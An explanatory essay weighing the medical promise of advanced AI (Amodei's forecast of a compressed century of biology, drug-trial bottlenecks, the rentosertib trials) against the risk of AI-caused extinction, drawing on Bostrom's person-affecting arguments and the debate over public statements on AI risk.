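# The medical promise of advanced AI weighed against its existential risk

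## What is being weighed against what?

Many researchers and company leaders in artificial intelligence (AI) expect that systems far more capable than people could cure most diseases and slow or even reverse ageing. Many of them also think the same systems could kill everyone or permanently end humanity's control over its future. People have argued for more than twenty years about how to weigh these prospects against each other. The debate began in moral philosophy and now divides people who work on AI.

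The first of two facts that make the question hard is the number of people who die. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives a figure of 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day, which writers on AI usually round to 170,000. Disease causes most of these deaths. According to Our World in Data's *Causes of Death*, non-communicable diseases caused about 75% of deaths in 2023 (including 32% from heart disease and 18% from cancers), while infections caused about 14%. These estimates assign each death to a single underlying disease or injury, so ageing is not listed as a cause, although the leading causes mostly kill old people. Some deaths could be prevented without new science. Around 14,000 of the people who die each day are children under five, and existing vaccines, basic medicines and rehydration treatment could save a large share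 of them.

Many people who build AI think it could kill everyone. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement describing extinction from AI as a risk on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the industry now say it could happen within the decade. A safety researcher leaving Anthropic put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Such figures are personal judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a failure rate. The death toll, by contrast, comes from registers, surveys and statistical models.

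### The terms

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task, such as predicting the folded shape of a protein. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, so a single system could do the desk work of both an accountant and a pharmacologist. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought, so it would understand cancer better than any oncologist and war better than any general. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does not precisely define AGI or superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) because, he says, his argument does not depend on the distinction. But the distinction matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to get the cures from weaker and safer systems.

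An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would not be an existential catastrophe if the rest recovered, but a machine dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would be one, even if it killed no one. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) used an older, slightly different definition, which refers to the destruction or stunting of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Read literally, that definition might not cover a future in which AI replaced humans and flourished. People who warn about existential risk from AI today generally mean the risk to humans.

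Ageing, in this debate, is the biological decline that makes the yearly chance of death rise steeply through adult life. In France in 1999, for example, people aged 60 to 64 died of respiratory disease at almost 440 times the rate of people aged 20 to 24, according to Our World in Data. Death rates from accidents and violence rise far more slowly with age.

The mortality hazard is the chance that a person alive at the start of a year will die during it. Bostrom puts it at 0.05% to 0.08% for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries. Much of the hope for medicine under superintelligence is that a person of eighty could have a hazard that low.

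Life expectancy comes in two kinds, and confusing them produces large errors. Period life expectancy is the average lifespan of a newborn if today's death rates at every age stayed fixed. For the world, it is roughly 73 years. It is not a forecast, because a child born this year will face the death rates of the 2090s at age seventy. Remaining life expectancy is the average number of years that people now alive have left. Bostrom puts it at 40 by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from 73 and rounding. This crude method if anything underestimates the figure, because someone who has reached 30 has already survived childhood and can expect to live past 73. Still, 40 years is the usual estimate of what the average living person stands to lose in a catastrophe.

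The last two terms come from ethics. A person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, human extinction tonight would be terrible because it would cut short about eight billion lives, but the children who would never be born add nothing to the loss. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might come to exist, so those missing generations could be nearly all of the loss.

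The version of the person-affecting view in *Astronomical Waste* includes, in principle, people who are certain to be born, but Bostrom explains why they usually don't count in practice. Any large decision changes which sperm fertilises which egg, so two different policies lead to two different sets of future people. Typically, then, no future person would exist under both policies, so none could be better off under one than the other.

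### How the argument developed

*Astronomical Waste* is about space and only incidentally about medicine. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who count all possible lives should put safety ahead of speed when developing technology. An advanced civilisation could support enormous numbers of happy people around other stars, and each year of delay in reaching that stage means some of those lives are never lived. But any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades, while galaxies last for billions of years, so even a small increase in the chance of ever reaching that stage is worth more than reaching it sooner.

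Bostrom's answer for the person-affecting view is less tidy and depends on what one expects of medicine. If nobody now alive will live to see the benefits, extinction would take about 40 years from each living person. That would make it one of the great human tragedies, comparable to poverty and disease, but not the one overriding concern. But a breakthrough in life extension might arrive in time, and Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance below about 1%, given how often technological forecasts fail. If there is such a chance, living people could lose an immense future either by dying of old age before the breakthrough or by dying in a catastrophe along with everyone else. Survival of the species is then not enough, since "it is crucial that extant people be saved", and speed has its own value, which must be weighed against safety.

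Two years later, *The Fable of the Dragon‑Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, told a story with no AI in it, about a dragon that eats 100,000 people a day. People have adapted to the dragon. They run the trains that deliver its victims and listen to moralists who praise the dignity of their fate, and for years the king ignores engineers who think they could build a missile to kill it. The dragon stands for ageing, and the moral is that people have compelling reasons to seek a cure and no good excuse for waiting. Bostrom estimated that about 70 people die for each minute of delay, or 100,000 a day. About 146,000 people died each day in 2005, according to United Nations figures tabulated by StatisticsTimes (2025), so his estimate in effect attributes roughly 70% of all deaths to ageing.

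The fable that readers remember as a plea for haste also includes a deliberate delay. A week before the planned launch, the scientist who runs the project reports that the missile is ready. Launching at once would save 700,000 people, but a miss would set the project back about four years. The king thinks for almost an hour, then sends her back to check everything again. On the story's own numbers he is probably right. Four more years of the dragon would kill about 146 million people, so waiting a week saves lives overall if the extra checks lower the chance of a miss by even half a percentage point. After the dragon is dead, the king regrets that the work began so late. The parallel with AI fails in one important way, because the kingdom would survive a miss and could try again four years later, while a superintelligence that went wrong in the way its critics fear would leave nobody to try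 again.

Bostrom joined the two lines of thought in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which ends by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". *Superintelligence 27*, a guide written for an online reading group, summarises one passage as saying that the person-affecting perspective instead favours speed, because people now alive are likely to die within the century and advanced technology might save them. The guide adds a neglected objection, that the case for haste is strong only while the living have little other hope. Once some specific technology offers even a modest chance of very long life, they have a great deal to lose, and a person who cares only about the living should become cautious about catastrophe again.

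In January 2015, one open letter could still express both hope and worry about AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks, said of AI's possible benefits that "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable". It asked only for more research on making AI systems do what people want them to do, and did not call for slowing down. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) records that the initial signatories included all three founders of DeepMind as well as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Over 11,000 people eventually signed.

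In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence of 22 words which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement did not mention AI's benefits. Critics replied that the signatories were still funding the technology they warned about, that talk of extinction made the companies' products seem more powerful than they were, and that it drew attention away from harms already under way. These are fair points about motive and priority, but they don't settle whether the risk is real.

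After 2023, people wrote separately about the promise and the danger of AI, which the 2015 letter had addressed together. Amodei published an essay in 2024 on the diseases that AI might end. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had also signed the 2015 letter, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. The same year, the Future of Life Institute issued a Statement on Superintelligence demanding a prohibition, which about 134,000 people have signed. Bostrom's 2026 paper partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares. It adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of the analysis and compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Worry inside the companies has also grown. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described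 a rapidly widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it.

### Three questions that people run together

The debate is about whether AI could deliver the cures, how likely a disaster is, and what trade-off between the two is acceptable. People on every side switch between these three questions, often within a sentence, and a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to all three.

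Whether AI could cure most disease and slow ageing depends on biology and how medical research works, and can't be inferred from the number of people who die each day. That number adds up to 63 million deaths for each year of delay, which is an upper limit on the deaths the delay would cause, because it assumes the AI could have prevented every one. If the AI could cure only cancer, the figure would be nearer 11 million a year, and many of the people it saved would die of heart disease not long afterwards.

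The likelihood of disaster depends on how AI systems behave and how carefully people build and use them, not on how badly anyone needs the cures. A complete assessment also has to compare that risk with the dangers of a world without superintelligence, such as engineered pandemics. Much of Bostrom's disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how likely disaster is. Someone who thinks doom is almost certain has little reason to accept the risk, however valuable the cures would be.

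How much extinction risk to accept in exchange for medical benefits is an ethical question, and two people who agree on all the facts can still answer it differently. Suppose both believe that superintelligence would end ageing and that the chance of extinction is 5%. If one counts only people alive today and the other also counts every future generation, the first may want to go ahead while the second wants to wait for as long as waiting makes the launch safer.

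The comparison also involves who gets to decide. A heart patient weighs the risk of surgery and consents to it, but with superintelligence a handful of companies and governments would choose for eight billion people. Some of those people are dying and others are newborn, so they have very different amounts to gain from haste. The Statement on Superintelligence would lift its proposed ban only with broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe, which concerns the likelihood of disaster, and strong public support, which concerns who decides. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement and went on building were not necessarily contradicting themselves. Calling extinction a serious risk is a claim about likelihood, and a person can make it and still think the gamble worth taking, or think that somebody else would take it anyway.

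## How could AI speed up medical research, and what would hold it back?

Whether AI could cure most diseases depends largely on what makes medical research slow. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Amodei, makes the best-known argument that a shortage of talent slows it most. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

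### The argument for a compressed century

Amodei counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, a condition that people often omit when they retell the forecast. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which can work alone on a task for weeks and control laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Such a system would be well beyond AGI and close to superintelligence. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

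Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things. His examples include cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a gene-editing method that biologists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Another is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient, reprogram them to attack a cancer and put them back.

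He then argues that such discoveries are rare because few people are good enough to make them. A tiny number of researchers make most of them, often several each, which looks more like skill than luck. Many discoveries also came later than they could have. For example, microbiologists had known about CRISPR since the 1980s, but another 25 years passed before anyone realised it could edit genes. Successful projects often began as cheap afterthoughts, so lack of money can't have been the main obstacle.

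Amodei thinks hundreds of these discoveries remain to be made. Most don't depend on one another, so many teams of AIs could pursue them at the same time. The AI he has in mind would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, telling robots or human technicians how to run them and inventing new instruments, rather than just analysing other people's data. He guesses that this would raise the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold. But he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

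Amodei lists many limits on how much AI could speed up research. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have too few measurements to choose between their many theories. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws, habits and ethics restrict what researchers may do to people, and the laws of physics restrict everything. Amodei expects AI to work around several of these limits in time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. He also expects AI to design better AI, but thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence helps little once something else is the constraint.

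Ten times as many major discoveries would not necessarily mean ten times as much progress. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and AI speeds up nothing else. If the two halves add together, total progress is 5.5 times as fast. But if they happen in sequence, because each discovery needs years of ordinary testing before it helps a patient, work that used to take ten years takes five and a half, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. Amodei argues that everything else in medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries, which may be true of the science but is much less clearly true of the testing.

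For the compressed century, he predicts that medicine will reliably prevent and treat nearly all natural infections, cure most genetic disease, prevent Alzheimer's disease, and cut both cancer cases and cancer deaths by 95% or more. But he thinks existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse, and some rare cancers would probably persist. He also expects human lifespan to double, which raises separate problems.

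The cancer figure doesn't quite follow from his reasoning. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and infers that human science would eliminate most cancer this century without AI. A 2% annual fall, compounded, would cut the death rate by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take about 148 years to reach 95%. A full century of progress at the recent pace would therefore fall short of his 95% figure. Reaching it would require cancer research to improve on its past trend as well as run faster.

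### What the heads of laboratories have forecast

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and founded the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, said in 2025 that AI might overcome all disease in as little as ten years (赵, 2026, *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*). Investors evidently take Isomorphic Labs seriously, since it raised $5 billion in November 2026.

Amodei's public forecasts have become bolder since his essay. In September 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that might offer a new way to edit genes, he again said AI could cure most diseases in five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). On 10 November, in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, he said cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".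 *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) compares this with the founders' more careful letter to investors, which refers to AI "potentially curing" such diseases. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei returned to roughly his original claim, that sufficiently powerful AI working with people could deliver a century of progress in ten years.

The dates are consistent. If powerful AI had arrived in 2026, five to ten years later would be 2031 to 2036, which fits "less than a decade". But the scope changed. The essay describes what might happen if everything goes right and expects some cancers to remain, while in the video none do. In 2024 Amodei also explained that Anthropic seldom talked about AI's benefits partly because companies that do so can sound like propagandists. A video that sells shares is a poor source for a calibrated forecast, although that doesn't make the forecast false.

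Germany's former health minister, Karl Lauterbach, called the ten-year timeline impossible. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, objected that cancer is many diseases and called the promise about mental illness "absolute fantasy". Marcus has criticised AI companies for years, but Amodei partly concedes the point about cancer in his own essay.

Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, raises a more useful objection because he gives numbers. 赵 reported that he expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to 8, and that this improvement will take a decade to achieve. Novartis has found that AI saves the most time in early discovery, where it can cut up to two years from an average of four. Narasimhan also hopes that the share of drugs entering human trials that succeed will rise from 8% to 12%. He explains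 that AI has much less to learn from in biology than in programming or language, because researchers understand perhaps 5% of what happens in the human body. Nobody has measured that 5%, so it is best read as "very little".

Narasimhan and Amodei disagree more about trials than about AI. The Novartis forecast assumes companies will keep testing drugs in animals and then in people, much as they do now. Amodei assumes AI will produce drugs so effective that trials will be quick.

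### Is talent really what is missing?

The CRISPR story supports Amodei less than it first seems to. In the 1980s scientists noticed repeated sequences in bacterial DNA that had no known purpose. In 2005 researchers recognised that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA, but only because others had by then sequenced enough viruses to compare. A cleverer microbiologist in 1990 would have lacked the data. Repeated discoveries by the same people are also ambiguous evidence, since a successful laboratory attracts money, equipment and the best students.

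*Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty's reply to Amodei's essay, argues that biology lacks experiments and good data more than it lacks computation. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, a routine part of most molecular biology experiments, can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Even in *E. coli*, the world's most studied microbe, hundreds of genes have no known function, and nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will work inside it. A superintelligence might therefore have too little data to reason from.

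McCarty also quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques on a project that kept failing. After six months, his laboratory found that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. A robot following its instructions perfectly would have kept failing unless it could notice an oily film on a dish and investigate the cause. A very capable AI with good cameras might handle this kind of problem, but it would still have to run the experiment again.

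McCarty wants Amodei's vision to come true and suggests ways to speed up laboratory work. Experiments would involve less waiting with a salt-marsh microbe that doubles every 9.4 minutes than with *E. coli*, which takes 20. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about 10 cents, but stopped falling around 2020. Another hundredfold drop would make many more experiments affordable. The most ambitious proposal is a virtual cell, a computer model accurate enough for scientists to use in experiments instead of living cells. Building one requires a great deal of the slow laboratory work that it would later replace. If McCarty is right, powerful AI would be used mostly for work on instruments and data in its first years, and the cures would come late in the period Amodei predicts or after it.

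Drug research has also become less productive despite several technical revolutions, including a billionfold improvement in DNA sequencing. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow’s Cures* (2026) reports that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, has fallen roughly eightyfold since 1950. Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) spelled backwards. OpenAI adds that the cost of developing a drug doubles about every nine years. At that pace an eightyfold change takes 57 years, so the eightyfold figure seems to cover the period only up to about 2010.

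This complicates Amodei's argument, because he lists cheap sequencing among the discoveries that drive progress. However, Eroom's law measures approved drugs per dollar, and science can advance while that number falls. A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, many of them now very cheap, and regulators ask for far more evidence than they did in 1950. OpenAI blames the decline on specialisation. It argues that researchers are now too specialised to follow neighbouring fields, and that an AI trained on the literature of every field could make the connections for them. The idea is plausible, though OpenAI sells such an AI. If specialisation is the main cause of the decline, AI should help enormously, but if the main cause is that laboratory tests are bad at predicting what will happen in people, faster laboratories will mostly increase the number of drugs that fail in trials.

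### One drug from target to patient

To develop a drug that prevents Alzheimer's disease, researchers first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity the drug will change. They still disagree about which protein that should be, though one called beta-amyloid is somehow involved. AI can search the genetic data and the whole literature for candidates in days. But that search can't establish that changing the target will help a living person, because the body has backup systems. McCarty recounts that when scientists deleted the gene for Akt1, a major signalling protein, in mice, about 40% of the animals died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal.

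Human genetics offers a partial way around this. People born with a faulty copy of a gene called PCSK9 have low cholesterol and unusually healthy hearts, so drug companies could be fairly confident that blocking the protein the gene makes would work before they tested a drug on anyone. AI that found more natural experiments like this would help companies avoid hopeless targets, which matters because most of the money and time in drug development goes on drugs that fail.

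AI helps most with designing a molecule to fit the target. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, cut the time needed to determine a structure from months to minutes. According to OpenAI, automated laboratories, in which AI chooses the experiments and robots run them, can shorten each round of designing, making and testing a molecule from months to days. Chemists still have to make the molecule and test its effects on cells, but this stage could conceivably become ten times faster.

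Researchers next test the drug in animals for signs of poisoning and evidence that it works, which takes months or longer. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's, so researchers breed strains with human genes that cause amyloid to build up in their brains. Many drugs that helped these mice did nothing for patients. Across diseases, only 7.9% of drugs that enter human trials win approval, according to OpenAI's figures, although nearly all of them looked promising in animals.

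Amodei replies that AI could develop better animal and cell models, or simulations that predict human responses directly. This would be a huge gain, perhaps the largest in the whole process. But people will trust a simulation only after checking it against many results in humans, which come from slow trials. Narasimhan thinks regulators might ask for less testing once researchers can show that their predictions are reliable, but he doesn't expect this to remove the need for animal and human tests within the next decade.

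Human trials have three phases. In phase I, a few dozen volunteers, usually healthy, take the drug so that researchers can check its safety and find a tolerable dose. Phase II tests it on perhaps a few hundred patients for the first real evidence that it works. Phase III compares it with a placebo or the best existing treatment, often in thousands of people. Trials took about 83 months on average between 2008 and 2013, and about 90 months over the following five years. AI can find suitable patients, improve the trial's design and spot early which versions of the treatment are failing. OpenAI cites an estimate that such tools could cut the clinical phase by more than 20%. Anthropic's founders say that their models cut the time needed to write trial reports from months to minutes. But these tools don't make a patient's disease progress any faster, so researchers still have to wait to see how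 a treatment affects it.

The strongest part of Amodei's essay is his argument that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and it takes a huge study to distinguish so small a benefit from chance. A drug with half the effect generally needs a trial with about four times as many patients.

A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's can finish much sooner if the drug works very well. Suppose 2,000 healthy older people join a trial, half of them take a placebo, and 1% of those on placebo develop the disease each year. After one year, a perfect drug would leave no cases in the treated group against about ten in the placebo group, which is already fairly convincing. If the drug prevented only 30% of cases, there would be about seven against ten, which could easily be luck. Researchers would need nearly 250 cases across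 both groups to be reasonably sure of detecting that effect, and this trial would take about 15 years to produce them.

Very good drugs would be faster to test. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which regulators cleared in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. But COVID was an unusually easy case. Infections were so common that the placebo groups produced plenty of cases within months, and governments paid for factories before the results were in. Alzheimer's develops over decades, so people might have to take even a perfect preventive drug at 50 for it to make a visible difference at 70. Safety testing also requires a minimum number of participants, however well a drug works. To be 95% confident that a drug kills fewer than one in 1,000 users, researchers must see about 3,000 people take it without a death from it.

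Trials can avoid the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as cholesterol does for heart attacks. Surrogates can save years but sometimes mislead. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an Alzheimer's drug called aducanumab because it cleared amyloid from the brain, though its two large trials gave conflicting results on whether it slowed the disease. The manufacturer abandoned it in 2024. Amodei says that researchers studying ageing most need biological markers that stay reliable even when drug developers are trying to improve them. AI might find such markers, but researchers would still have to follow people for long enough to confirm that the markers predict health.

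The review of finished applications accounts for little of the delay that people often blame on regulators. The FDA's review time has fallen from 26.6 months to 9.9 since 1992, so abolishing the review would save less than a year out of 12. Regulators affect the timeline much more through the evidence they require beforehand. Amodei favours reforming the trial system and suggests that some new jurisdictions might offer trials with less bureaucracy. The FDA took a small step in December 2025, when it accepted its first AI tool for use in drug development. The tool assesses liver disease in trials.

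An approved drug still has to reach people. Amodei says medicine has a better record of reaching people than most technologies, because they generally get to use a drug once it exists. That is truer in rich countries than in poor ones, where many young children still die because they lack existing vaccines and basic medicines. He acknowledges this problem and is less confident about solving it than about inventing treatments. He guesses that about half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

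How fast a treatment spreads depends a good deal on what it is. Factories can make a pill or a single-dose vaccine by the million. CAR-T therapy has to be made separately from each patient's own cells and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, while annual GDP per person in sub-Saharan Africa is about $2,000. AI could improve the logistics and design treatments that are easier to deliver. Amodei mentions altering mosquitoes so they can't carry a disease, which would spare health workers from treating millions of people one by one. But governments have to support the programme and people have to accept the treatment, and he admits that some will refuse.

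### What a speed-up would buy

Even if AI greatly sped up discovery, the part it does best, the length of trials would still limit how quickly new drugs arrive. Suppose discovery, including animal tests, takes 4 years and trials take 7, for a total of 11. If AI made discovery ten times faster, that stage would take 0.4 years and the total would fall to 7.4, making the whole process about one and a half times as fast. Even instant discovery would only reduce the total to 7 years.

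Doubling the share of drugs that pass trials doubles the number approved, though each drug still takes just as long to develop. Suppose projects start at a steady rate, 100 drugs enter trials each year once the first projects finish discovery, and 8 of every 100 are eventually approved. The table shows how many drugs would be approved within 20 years of the first projects starting.

| What changes | Years from start to approval | Approved out of 100 entering trials | Total approved by year 20 |
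|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 8 | 72 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 7.4 | 8 | 101 |
| Twice the share pass | 11 | 16 | 144 |
| Both | 7.4 | 16 | 202 |
| Both, and trials a fifth shorter | 6 | 16 | 224 |

In this example, picking drugs that work helps more than finding them ten times faster. It also costs less, because the industry runs about six trial programmes for each success instead of twelve or thirteen. The rise in the success rate that Narasimhan hopes for, from 8% to 12%, would have half this effect.

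Even the best row gives only about three times as many approvals as the baseline. Amodei imagines that a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. If every drug moved that fast and 16 in every 100 succeeded, there would be 304 approvals by year 20, a little over four times the baseline. A tenfold gain would require many more drugs to enter trials each year. Amodei expects this to happen because millions of AI researchers would work in parallel. But those drugs would need volunteers, doctors and clinics, which AI can't copy as it copies itself. The World Economic Forum's *Strategic Choices in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise predicts that the bottleneck will move from discovery to development and gathering evidence. Very effective drugs would ease the shortage because each trial would need fewer patients.

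Counting approvals doesn't measure how good the drugs are, and one cure for Alzheimer's would be worth more than a hundred drugs that each add two months of life. But a cure has to go through trials too. If trials still take seven years, a drug has to enter its first trial by November 2029 to be approved by November 2036, the end of Amodei's decade. If he is right that the whole process can shrink to about a year, researchers have until late 2035 to start the first trial.

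## What has AI done for medicine so far?

The best evidence that AI saves lives comes from hospital care. AI has also shortened the early stages of drug discovery. However, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, which its editors last checked on 18 November 2026, lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. Nobody has yet shown that a treatment found by AI slows ageing in people.

### Findings in the laboratory

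AI has produced more results in the laboratory than at any stage closer to patients. According to *AI in Drug Discovery* (Khairil, Koay and colleagues, 2026), AlphaFold's database held more than 214 million predicted protein structures by 2024. AlphaFold's developers won a share of that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

However, drug designers need more than a protein's overall shape. Proteins move as they work, and AlphaFold models this movement poorly. It also misplaces 7% to 20% of side chains, the small groups of atoms that stick out from a protein's backbone. Drugs often have to bind to these groups, so a prediction that is accurate overall can still be wrong in the pocket where the drug binds.

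Khairil and colleagues estimate that AI cuts the time needed to choose a target and find a first promising molecule by 30% to 70%. Much of the evidence for such savings comes from the companies themselves or from economic models. The possible gene-editing tool that Claude found in 2026 is also at this early stage and is a long way from being a treatment.

### Rentosertib, from target to phase III

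Rentosertib, a pill from the company Insilico Medicine, is a particularly good test of AI because software picked its target and designed the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs, mostly in older people. Untreated patients typically survive two to three years. Two existing drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the loss of lung function but don't restore it.

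*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the target. The researchers gave a program called PandaOmics molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients. Some of its methods looked for genes that behave differently in diseased tissue, some for genes closely connected to others already linked to the disease, and some for trends in papers, grant applications and clinical trials. The program combined the scores into one ranked list. To check the approach, the researchers had trained it on data from before a certain date and tested whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later, which is easier than predicting what will help patients.

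People also narrowed the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) and certain receptors, and filtered for new targets that a small molecule could block. A kinase called TNIK came first among five finalists. The software had found a sensible connection between things biologists already knew. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, and others had connected it to several signalling pathways that drive scarring, but nobody had studied it as a target for treating IPF.

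A second program, Chemistry42, designed the molecule. Other scientists had already determined TNIK's structure, so the team could target the pocket where the enzyme holds ATP, the cell's fuel. They told the program to propose molecules that form a hydrogen bond at a particular point in the pocket and reach into a cavity behind it. Kinases differ more in that cavity than in the main pocket, so a drug that fills it is less likely to block kinases other than TNIK.

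The chemists then made and tested some of the proposed molecules. The first successful ones bound TNIK tightly, but liver enzymes broke them down quickly and they barely dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing led to rentosertib. It took about 18 months to get from discovering the target to choosing a drug candidate. Rentosertib blocks TNIK more strongly than any other kinase the team measured, but it also blocks several others involved in scarring, so if it helps patients, that won't prove the software was right about TNIK.

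After the drug reduced scarring in mice and rats, Insilico tested it in 78 healthy volunteers and in a separate phase I trial in China, and found no serious safety problem. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, a 12-week phase IIa trial (a small early version of phase II) with 71 patients. Researchers randomly assigned 18 patients to each of three doses (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day) and 17 to a placebo. Neither the patients nor the researchers knew who was taking what.

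The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 ml in the 60 mg group and fell by 20.3 ml in the placebo group. This is promising because any gain is unusual in IPF.

The result is also fragile. The 95% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true average, was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo group. Combining the two gives a difference of about 119 ml, with an interval from slightly below zero to nearly 250 ml. Luck could therefore explain the whole difference, especially since 60 mg was the best of three doses. Lung capacity measurements also vary a great deal. According to *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico's own account of the trial, two patients' readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the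 start of treatment.

Side effects occurred in 72% of patients on the lowest dose, 83% on each of the higher doses and 71% on placebo. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) reports that seven patients stopped treatment because of liver injury or poor liver function, four of whom were also taking nintedanib. Only 12 of the 18 patients on the top dose completed the course, compared with 88% on placebo. Patients with IPF would probably have to take the drug for years, so liver problems within 12 weeks are a serious concern.

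The first patient in the phase III trial took a dose in September 2026. About 320 people at 47 centres in China will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, which should be enough to show whether the gain in lung function is real. The trial registry expects the main results in October 2029, more than six years after phase IIa began. Phase IIa was also entirely in China, so a smaller American trial matters for showing whether the drug works elsewhere. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* gives the American trial's planned size as 60 adults.

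### The wider record of AI-designed drugs

One drug can't show whether AI improves the odds of success in general. The most widely quoted count comes from Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that the group found 75 AI-discovered molecules had entered human trials since 2015, and 67 were still in trials in 2023. By the end of that year, 24 had completed phase I and 21 of these had succeeded, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. In phase II, only about 40% succeeded. ProMarket reports that there were no phase III results to analyse, because the first AI-designed drugs are only now reaching that stage.

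How good this looks depends on which usual success rates it is compared with. BCG compared its figures with rates of 40% to 65% in phase I and about 40% in phase II. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives usual rates of 52% and 28.9%, while AIAIAI.FYI quotes FDA figures of about 70% and 33%.

The samples are too small to be conclusive. A result of 21 out of 24 is compatible with a true success rate of about 68% to 97%, which is clearly better than 52% but not clearly better than 70%. The Phase II results are even less certain. If four out of ten drugs succeeded, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

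If the pattern is real, a simple explanation is that success in phase I depends mostly on the molecule, while success in phase II depends mostly on the target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that AI is good at designing well-behaved molecules but hasn't yet made choosing a target less risky. Critics add that many AI companies work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. If so, the high phase I rate partly reflects which projects the companies chose.

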